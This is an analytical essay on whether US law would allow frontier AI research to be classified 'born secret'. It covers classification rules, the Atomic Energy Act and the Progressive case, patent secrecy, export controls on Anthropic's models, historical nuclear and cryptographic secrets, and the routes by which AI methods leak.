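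Both men also had reasons to tell the story. Their firm invests in start-ups, which would suffer if the government limited AI to a few large companies. Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Donald Trump, according to *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, The Free Press' page for a December 2024 podcast on which he made similar accusations. The Free Press also disclosed that he and his wife had been small early investors in it.

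The conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, reposted a clip from that podcast in March 2026 and wrote "True". But Sacks hadn't served under Biden, and the clip was about government control of AI companies, not classification. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's description of the Biden administration's meetings, though Altman's answer was about limiting AI to a few companies.

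The closest thing to an official reply seems to have come from Ben Buchanan, Biden's former White House adviser on AI. In March 2025 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he had met Andreessen once and that they had discussed start-ups and competition. He pointed to the administration's record of promoting competition but didn't directly confirm or deny Andreessen's account. That record includes a July 2024 Commerce Department report, published two months after the meeting, which recommended against restricting open-weight models for the time being. That recommendation is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to ban them.

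There is little reason to think the Biden administration planned to classify mathematics, though someone at the meeting probably did mention classified physics. The remark also exaggerates what happened in the Cold War. The born-secret rule covered nuclear weapons and related technology, but universities kept teaching nuclear physics and physicists kept publishing. Horowitz wonders whether secrecy has held back fundamental physics ever since, but gives no example of a hidden discovery.

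Andreessen's broader worry doesn't depend on whether his story is true. A born-secret law for AI would favour large companies that could afford secure offices and cleared staff, and would make much open-source work impossible. Under current rules, officials may not classify information to restrain competition, but a start-up that couldn't see the classified information would struggle to prove that they had done so.

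The worry extends to both parties. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. A president with the power to classify a company's research methods could also threaten its business with every other customer.

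## Whether US law would allow it

A president cannot currently simply declare a private company's research methods secret. The ordinary classification rules don't apply to them, and the laws that do apply to private work cover only nuclear information, patent applications and exports. Congress could pass a broader law, but courts would have to decide whether it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

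### Ordinary classification

Obama's order doesn't cover most private research because the government doesn't own or control it. The order defines control as an agency's authority to regulate access to information that the agency originated or took over from a predecessor. An agency therefore can't gain control of a company's training method just by regulating the company or deciding that the method is dangerous.

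An executive order is the president's instruction to the executive branch. It also binds contractors and people with clearances, because they have agreed to follow the rules, but it does not require secrecy from a researcher who has made no such agreement. Jimmy Carter's 1978 order explicitly barred officials from classifying the results of non-government research unless those results revealed classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in them. Obama's order has no such sentence, but its ownership condition has much the same effect.

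Obama's order also forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protection is weaker because officials decide what is clearly related. It would probably cover a theory of why large neural networks learn so well, but not a technique for making models better at breaking into computers. Much frontier research falls between the two.

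A government contract removes this obstacle, and the staff who work under it sign agreements that courts will enforce. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for review, and let the government take his profits. The government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Contracts are therefore the safest legal way to classify AI research, and they need no new law. But a company can refuse to sign, and a contract for one military model doesn't cover the company's other research.

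Officials who wanted to compel a company might turn to the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the act would not be enough because it is a tool for securing supplies. It lets the president prioritise government orders, punish hoarding and collect information, but not stop people from publishing. They also cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. They conclude that no agency can now classify frontier AI research. Aaron Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, and both favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

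That conclusion is probably right, though a little less certain than they suggest. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied this requirement to national security or foreign policy. Nobody had tested the Defense Production Act's limits in court over AI either. Biden's 2023 order used the act to make developers report on large training runs, but nobody challenged the order before Trump revoked it.

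### What a born-secret law covers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 avoids the problem of ownership by defining secrets by their subject. Restricted Data is all data concerning:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Someone who works out a bomb design alone, from library books, therefore has Restricted Data. A person who discloses it without meaning harm can still face up to ten years in prison if they had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop someone who is about to break the law.

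Congress would find it much harder to define secret data for AI than for nuclear technology. A definition such as "all data concerning the training of AI models" would cover university courses and software already in use around the world. A narrower law could list the important methods, but rivals could learn from the list where to look unless it was secret too, and researchers can't easily obey a secret list. The nuclear definition works partly because few people handle plutonium or design weapons.

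The list would also need frequent changes. Under the ordinary federal process Mark and Scher describe, the White House budget office may review a significant proposed rule for up to 90 days, the public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the budget office may take another 90 days to review the final version. These steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time officials spend writing the rule and answering comments. The process has exceptions for military matters and emergencies, and Mark and Scher want Congress to write further exemptions into any AI law. Faster rulemaking would keep up with the research better, but scientists would have less chance to point out that officials were about to ban something harmless.

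### The *Progressive* case

American courts came closest to judging the born-secret rule in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly.

The magazine had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had taken only five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no clearance. With the Energy Department's permission, he spent six months visiting weapons plants and interviewing employees, and he pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works. He and the editors wanted to show that secrecy was stifling public debate.

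A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who saw a draft urged the magazine not to publish the article, then sent it to the Energy Department. The editors also sent the department a final draft. Officials told them it contained Restricted Data, and when the editors refused to hold the article back, the government went to court on 8 March.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade *The Progressive* to publish any Restricted Data in its article on the hydrogen bomb. He issued the order the day after the government sued, and said he would think long and hard before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, then the dictator of Uganda.

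An order of this kind is a prior restraint, a government ban on something before it is published. American courts almost never allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The justices didn't agree on a single test, but courts and lawyers often use Justice Potter Stewart's, which allows a ban only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

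Government lawyers argued that the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed such orders and that a working weapon was more dangerous than a history. They also said it didn't matter that Morland had done the work himself. The magazine replied that everything in the article came from public sources. A physicist at a government laboratory swore that any competent colleague could derive it from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the bomb's inventors. The most important evidence was secret. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances, which would have obliged them to keep quiet, so they couldn't attend the closed hearing, and their lawyers couldn't tell them what happened there.

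On 28 March Warren granted a longer-lasting order. He reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour might lead to nuclear annihilation, which would make free speech worthless. The government had claimed only that publication would make other countries more likely to get the bomb, or help them get it sooner, not that it would cause immediate disaster.

The secret came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, but Warren ruled that the government had declassified it by mistake and that this didn't make it public. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that officials' sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, wrote a letter to a senator setting out what he had deduced. A Wisconsin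 newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case.

Two weeks later, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) with a one-word ruling, "dismissed". Morland's article appeared in the November issue, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

The born-secret rule is therefore still law, but no appeals court has decided whether it is constitutional. Warren's decision was a preliminary ruling by a single trial judge, and other judges needn't follow it. The government then dropped the case, which avoided an appeal it might have lost.

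### Models that contain nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act could already apply to some AI models. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, a post from Princeton University, Zhang and Henderson ask what happens if a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon. They point out that the government saw Morland's offence as combining concepts that nobody had disclosed together before. A language model could do the same with text from the public internet.

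They distinguish between models whose weights are released and models whose weights the company keeps. Users can remove the safeguards from a released model and get at any nuclear information inside, so the weights, or the part of them that holds the information, might be "born secret" as soon as training puts the information there. If the company keeps the weights and filters the model's answers, perhaps only an answer that reveals a secret would count as secret.

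A developer could not easily claim that it had no reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren more or less assumed the magazine had such reason once he found the article dangerous. AI companies regularly warn that their models might help people make weapons, and prosecutors could quote those warnings against them. The Energy Department could also subpoena a developer to examine its model's answers.

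No court has ruled on any of this. Treating only some of a model's weights as secret would be especially hard, because nobody can reliably identify which weights hold a given fact. A court might also hesitate to treat a file that people can't read as a communication of its contents. Zhang and Henderson themselves wonder whether restricting information still makes sense if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. In any case, the law would cover these models because of the nuclear weapons information they contain, and it would not cover the methods used to train them.

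### Patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can restrict private research on any subject, but only if someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office lets defence agencies inspect applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year. It can renew the order indefinitely. An inventor who knowingly publishes anyway faces up to two years in prison and loses the patent rights. Inventors can claim compensation.

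In the early 2020s about 6,000 of these orders were in force at a time, most of them renewals. Only a few dozen new orders a year applied to private inventors who had received no government money.

In 1978 the Patent Office, at the NSA's request, imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied to patent an encryption device. His university protested, and the office soon withdrew the order. An AI researcher can avoid such an order by not applying for a patent. Many wouldn't apply anyway, because applications usually become public after 18 months and a company with a valuable training method would rather keep it as a trade secret.

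### Export controls

Export law can restrict private research even when no government contract or patent application is involved. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program. He sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code, the form of a program that people read and write, is speech. Three years later, two of three appeals judges ruled that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials too much discretion and did not provide for prompt review by a court.

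The appeals court then withdrew this decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. Like *The Progressive*, Bernstein's case ended without a binding answer. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code does. Mark and Scher read Bernstein's victory narrowly, arguing that he won because he was using his program the way academics use papers, to explain ideas to each other.

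The Commerce Department itself wrote the current exemption for published technology, and has narrowed it before, for some encryption software and for computer files that can be used to make guns. Controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026).

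The export order against Anthropic in June 2026 went well beyond earlier practice. It was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs a licence. It covered access by any foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

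The reason was a reported "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general use. In *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that Amazon had found the jailbreak. Anthropic called the technique simple and said that equivalent techniques existed for other public models.

The Commerce Department relied on two powers in the letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

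Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in the letter's legal basis. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter didn't identify one. The department had also said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. And the department had used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

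An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. On 30 June, 18 days after sending the letter, the department withdrew the order. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The withdrawal may leave the court with nothing to decide. If so, officials could send a similar letter to another company without knowing whether the first was legal.

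The June order restricted the use of models and didn't stop anyone from publishing research. An unpublished training method fits the legal definition of technology better than a finished model does, so a letter about methods might have a firmer legal basis. Such a letter could stop a company from sharing a method with many of its foreign staff, and it would not require a vote in Congress or a public announcement.

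### Whether an AI secrecy law would survive in court

Mark and Scher think that Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI, but they are far from sure that courts would let the government enforce it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The First Amendment protects AI research. Academic work has the strongest claim, and commercial work may get less protection.
2. A court order that stops a researcher from publishing is a classic prior restraint.
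3. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional, and make an exception only for direct, immediate and irreparable harm.
4. The law could therefore survive if the government proved that publishing the research would cause harm of this kind.

The last step is the weakest. In September 2025, Mark and Scher conceded that AI had not yet caused destruction that the government could show a judge, whereas everyone in Warren's courtroom knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. By June 2026, officials could point to reports that Mythos finds unknown software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. But evidence that a model is dangerous does not show that publishing a paper would be. Before a new training method hurts anyone, somebody has to read about it, obtain enough chips, train a model, and misuse it or lose control of it, so the government would struggle to argue that the harm is direct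 or immediate.

A judge might nevertheless follow Warren, who allowed the restraint even though the danger was distant. If publication carries even a small risk of human extinction, waiting for proof could be fatal. However, physicists didn't dispute that hydrogen bombs worked, while AI researchers disagree sharply about whether superintelligence would kill people. Mark and Scher found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative danger, even an existential one.

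Congress could instead punish publication afterwards, which isn't a prior restraint. Courts might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied a similarly demanding standard in 2010, when it upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Court didn't require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher use that case to defend limits on releasing models, but it could also help the government punish researchers. Punishment after publication would be less useful for keeping secrets, since the method would already be public.

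They also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government could restrict the release of weights much more easily than the publication of methods. That would help people who want to guard only the weights much more than it would help Aschenbrenner.

### A researcher about to post a training method

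Suppose an American researcher, working alone and with her own money, finds a way to halve the computing power needed to train a frontier model. She has never held a security clearance, and she plans to post the method online.

| Route | Could it stop her today? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classification | No | A government contract, or classified information in her work |
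| Atomic Energy Act | No | Nuclear secrets in what she posts |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | A patent application, followed by a secrecy order |
| Export controls | Probably not | A new rule that removes the exemption for published work, or an untested order sent to her before she posts |

A born-secret law for AI could make it a crime for a researcher to post her method online, but officials could block the post only if they learned of it beforehand. They might then get a temporary order within a day, as they did in 1979. To get a longer one, they would have to persuade a judge a few weeks later that the method was dangerous enough. If she had already posted it, they could only prosecute her, and a trial might confirm to foreign governments that the method worked.

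Officials would be more likely to begin by asking the researcher not to publish. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to change an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine reluctantly agreed and burned the 3,000 copies it had already printed. Under today's law, the researcher could refuse and post her method anyway.

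## Whether the secrets could be kept

Even a lawful secrecy order achieves little if rivals steal the secret or work it out themselves. Governments have tried to hide scientific discoveries, especially in nuclear physics and cryptography. They have since released many of the records, so we can see roughly how long each discovery stayed secret and what outsiders believed in the meantime.

### The atomic bomb

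American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone abroad had responded to his 1940 discovery that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. He found no response, and noticed that the leading Western fission researchers had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded from their silence that their governments had made the work secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

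Historians disagree about how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because a source in London had told Moscow about British plans for a bomb the previous autumn. But Flyorov reached his conclusion without a spy, by noticing that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. A rival could likewise infer that an AI method was promising if American companies suddenly stopped publishing on it, although they already publish so little that the clue would be weaker.

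The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima in August 1945. Germany, the enemy the project's founders feared most, didn't find out either. When the bomb fell, the British were holding ten German nuclear scientists and secretly recording their conversations. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous of them, at first refused to believe the news.

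The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union, then an ally. The two most important spies were Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled the Nazis, and Ted Hall, who was 19 when he offered his help to Moscow. Both were communists. Soviet spies took about 10,000 pages of technical material from the project, including the design of the plutonium bomb. The design came from two sources, which helped reassure Soviet scientists that it wasn't an American trick.

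The first Soviet bomb copied the stolen American design for a plutonium bomb. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, estimates that spying saved one to two years. It also undermined an American and British effort to buy up the world's best uranium ore. That effort made it harder for the Soviet Union to build the simpler uranium bomb, but poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium. American controls on AI chips could fail in a similar way if stolen methods let China do more with worse chips.

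American officials badly overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. An intelligence committee repeated both dates on 1 July 1949. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September, but a CIA memorandum dated 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the test on 23 September.

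The analysts didn't know that Moscow had the American design. But in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the project's science, had warned that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years. The Soviet Union took four, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had spoken of as long as 20. Bush and Conant were closer because they paid more attention to how quickly competent physicists could repeat the work than to how well the Army guarded it.

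The working design of the hydrogen bomb stayed hidden from the public for 28 years, from 1951, when American scientists found it, until 1979, when *The Progressive* published it. For most of that time, secrecy did not keep the design from the governments that most wanted it. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1979, though historians still argue about how much help each of them had.

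### What the Smyth Report gave away

The US government published its own account of the Manhattan Project on 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project, wrote it at Groves's request, and it became a bestseller.

Smyth wanted scientists to be able to explain the bomb to other citizens, who would have to decide what to do about it. Groves also wanted to set limits, because tens of thousands of former employees were about to start talking. With a single approved text, they would know what they could discuss and that everything else was off limits.

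Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, agreed on rules for what to include. A fact could appear if it mattered to understanding the project or would really help American scientists, and if competent scientists already knew it or could deduce it. A fact could also appear if it had no real bearing on making bombs, or if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

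That last rule would release much AI research, since many university groups have enough computing power for about half the innovations Barnett catalogued. But the rule measures how hard an experiment is to run, and in AI the hard part is often knowing which experiment to try.

Smyth covered the physics freely but left out most of the chemistry, the metallurgy and the design of the weapon. As a result, readers got the impression that physicists had built the bomb almost alone, when most of the effort had gone into huge factories for producing uranium and plutonium.

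Soviet officials used the report as a checklist of problems and a textbook for the thousands of engineers they were drafting into their own project. It also suggested which methods were worth pursuing. Groves had focused on protecting the most advanced technical details, while his critics worried that a rough outline of the American programme would save the Soviets time. The historian Michael Gordin thinks the critics were more right than wrong, though neither side knew at the time how much spies had given the Soviets.

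The first version included a sentence hinting that by-products of fission could stop a reactor, as had briefly happened at the first large plutonium reactor. Groves had that sentence removed from the Princeton edition, his only cut after publication, but anyone who compared the two versions could find what he wanted to hide.

### Codes and ciphers

In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Until then, the sender of a coded message had to get the key to the recipient safely, and governments put a lot of effort into distributing keys. Under Ellis's scheme, the recipient would publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them.

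Ellis didn't know how to make this work. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, based on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method the next year, and GCHQ kept all their work secret.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in California, published the general idea and a method like Williamson's in 1976. Three scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. None of them knew of the British work. Williamson's method had stayed secret for only about two years, and Cocks's for about four. But GCHQ didn't admit to its discoveries until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, so for two decades almost everyone outside the agencies believed that academics had been first.

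GCHQ gained little from its head start. Ellis told Diffie that the academics had done far more with the idea than GCHQ had. Public-key methods now protect online shopping and banking, uses that a spy agency had little reason to develop in 1973.

Another discovery stayed hidden much longer. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard found a powerful way to attack ciphers. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the differences spread. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out parts of the key. IBM strengthened its cipher against the attack, and the NSA asked the company not to explain the changes because an explanation would have revealed the method.

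Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the technique around 1990 and called it differential cryptanalysis. The secret had lasted about 16 years. During that time, many outsiders suspected that the NSA had planted a hidden weakness in the standard. They were right that the agency had wanted a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. But the unexplained parts of the design made the cipher stronger, as IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed in 1994.

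The reason one secret lasted 16 years and others only a few isn't entirely clear. Few people outside government studied ciphers in the early 1970s, but many more did by 1990. IBM was also a single company with a reason to cooperate. AI research today involves far more people, spread across many companies and countries, and looks more like the cryptography of 1990.

The NSA also tried to slow academic cryptographers. From 1981 it asked them to send it their papers before publication, under a voluntary scheme recommended by a committee of academics and officials. Authors could ignore the agency's advice. In 1989, after the NSA persuaded Xerox not to publish an encryption paper by its employee Ralph Merkle, the programmer John Gilmore received a copy and posted it online.

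Computer security experts came to agree that hiding a system's design is usually a poor way to protect it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes this as a "hard-fought broad-based consensus" and asks what AI developers can learn from it. The lesson applies only partly to AI. Publishing a cipher or a training method lets outsiders find its faults. The cipher's users remain safe because their keys are secret, but a rival can use the training method to train a model. The consensus is therefore much better evidence for letting outsiders examine how a model behaves than for publishing how to build one.

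### How far behind the frontier others are

AI companies already hide much more than they used to. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of the safety organization FAR.AI recalled that a few years earlier nearly everything about training a language model was public. By 2025 outsiders didn't know how large the leading models were. Yet the number of developers at or near the frontier was growing, which he hadn't thought obvious in advance because training runs had become much more expensive.

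The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A few months earlier, it had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by about three months. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to eight months for open-weight models. These estimates cover different periods and sets of models, so the differences between them may not mean much.

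The gap could be smaller for some dangerous skills. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China reported in November 2026 on a joint investigation they had opened that April. They cite an American developer's finding that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release just five months before. Zhipu's model is open, and the committees say anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

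The committees conclude that the United States can no longer assume it is safely six months ahead. But their own example shows a gap of five months, which is not very different, and it compares only one skill. Access has changed more, because Anthropic could choose who used Mythos and nobody can control who uses Zhipu's model.

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and American companies may have better ones in private. If Kokotajlo is right that they keep new capabilities to themselves for three to nine months, and Chinese companies release theirs quickly, the real gap could be closer to a year. But Chinese companies may also hold models back, and they may tune the ones they release to do well on public tests.

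The value of a lead depends on how fast methods improve. RAND reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are m months behind needs 2^(m/8) times as much computing power, which is about 1.8 times for a seven-month lag and 3.4 times for a 14-month lag. Aschenbrenner gives a much larger range, 10 to 100 times, because he assumes secrecy would keep rivals two to four years behind. The measured gap of seven months also reflects China's shortage of advanced chips, so the gap in methods alone may be smaller.

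### How AI secrets get out

Classification would close some of the routes by which methods and models now reach rivals, make others harder to use, and leave a few untouched.

| Route | Example | What classification would do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Papers by American companies | Stop them, but not papers from China |
| Staff changing jobs | Researchers who leave American companies for Chinese ones | Make it a crime to share what they know |
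| Theft by an insider | A former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 | Bring vetting, monitoring and stricter limits on access |
| Hacking | The 2023 break-in at OpenAI | Help if it puts the work on isolated networks |
| Copying through a model's answers | Chinese developers' use of fake accounts | Nothing while the model is on sale |
| Independent discovery | Public-key cryptography | Nothing |

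The case for stricter controls on insiders has become stronger since Aschenbrenner wrote. The Google engineer whose case he cited has been convicted of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information on behalf of China. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. He has not been convicted, but prosecutors say he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture.

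The story also reports that OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, where any employee with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own. The mess may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. In July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reach the shared code.

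The sealed rooms and isolated computers that Aschenbrenner wants would have made most of this harder. But a company could adopt these measures without classification, and marking documents Secret in an ordinary office would not have stopped the recorder or the hackers.

Companies also lose secrets by accident. Zvi's *AI #162* describes two leaks at Anthropic within days of each other in spring 2026. One revealed the existence of Mythos, which was then unreleased, and the other revealed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Official secrecy would give employees a stronger reason to be careful, but it couldn't have made the existence of Mythos secret again after the leak.

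Staff who change jobs can legally take methods with them, as long as they don't take documents or reveal trade secrets. Researchers often move between American companies, and some go to China. Wu Yonghui left a senior job at Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Classification could deter such people from talking, but officials would find it hard to tell whether someone was using a secret or had good judgement about which experiments would work. RAND points out that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories.

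Distillation copies a model's abilities through its answers and doesn't require a spy. The copier sends the model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model learns much of what the original can do, and the copier doesn't have to discover how the original learned it. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used o1, an OpenAI model, in this way to build R1. The House Homeland Security Committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers distilling models through fake accounts and networks that hide where the questions come from.

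Distillation needs a model to copy, so the copier is always somewhat behind, and it transfers skills better than the ability to make the next advance. A developer can block suspicious accounts, limit how many questions each customer may ask and hide the model's reasoning, but the only sure protection is to keep the model off the market. Sella Nevo, who led the work on RAND's guide to protecting weights, says nobody yet has a reliable way to put an AI system online and be sure that attackers can't extract sensitive information from it. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), he contrasts this with cryptography, where people know from long experience that they can use a key 100 million times without giving it away.

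### Whether AI will rediscover what is hidden

In a lecture released on 13 November 2026, Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, said secrecy will protect less than it used to, according to ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*. The columnist explains that as AI takes over more of science, a rival won't need to steal a secret because its own AI can find the same thing. He adds that AI has already reached some unpublished scientific findings by itself.

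GCHQ's experience supports the general idea, since researchers with no access to its files found its methods within a few years. AI would shorten that time by trying more ideas faster. It may also help people reconstruct a secret from fragments. In The National Law Review's *AI May Be the Missing Link to Your Company's Trade Secret Theft*, a lawyer says several clients worry that AI helped a thief or competitor do this with stolen information, though the article doesn't report that anyone has proved it.

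The rediscovery argument is weaker where discovery takes expensive experiments. An AI can propose a thousand training methods, but testing which of them work in a large model still takes chips. A rival with fewer chips would test them more slowly, and learning from a secret result which ones had failed could save it a lot of money. Even a rival that rediscovered every method would not have the weights and would still have to train its own model.

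The value of a secret also depends on how much AI speeds up each side. Suppose a rival's scientists would need 12 months to find a hidden method, but AI makes them four times as fast, so they need three. If the secret project also works four times as fast, it makes 12 months' worth of ordinary progress in those three months, and its lead in technology is as large as before. If the project has better AI than the rival and works eight times as fast, it makes 24 months' worth. Achiam may therefore be right that secrets won't last as long, but the side that keeps them could still gain as much or more from them.

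### What secrecy costs the project

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, shows why it is hard to have both speed and secrecy. Groves wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, persuaded him to let its scientists discuss the whole problem and held regular meetings for them. Most accounts credit this openness with helping them finish the bomb in time, but those scientists included Fuchs and Hall, who both spied for the Soviet Union.

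Stricter compartments elsewhere nearly caused an accident. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, hadn't been told what they were making, or that water makes a smaller amount of uranium dangerous, so they were storing it in ways that could have set off a chain reaction. Los Alamos sent Feynman to the plant, where he had to insist that it could be safe only if its staff understood the danger. An AI project could have the same problem if the people who test a model for dangerous behaviour aren't allowed to know how their colleagues trained it.

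Hiring would suffer too. An ordinary background check can take months or years. AI Frontiers cites figures suggesting that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come originally from China. Those figures count researchers by where they took their first degree, and many of those from China now work there, so the figures don't show the share at American companies. Even so, a project that turned away everyone with family in China would lose many talented researchers, some of them to China.

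The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks that top engineers who were told to move to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. That wouldn't be possible if the government had closed frontier research to start-ups, but the engineers could still move abroad or find other work. The companies also use openness to recruit. In an email that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that the company would eventually be right to stop sharing its science, but that sharing was the best strategy for the moment "for recruitment purposes".

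Nevo expects the burden to be lighter than critics fear. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't need direct access to the full weights of the best models, so only small groups would have to work in isolation. This could protect weights, but it would do little to protect methods, because the researchers who invent and test them make up a large part of the staff and need to talk to one another.

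Companies already find much milder measures a burden. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, one person told Reuters. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so fierce. Aschenbrenner would answer that this is why the government should impose the same rules on everyone.

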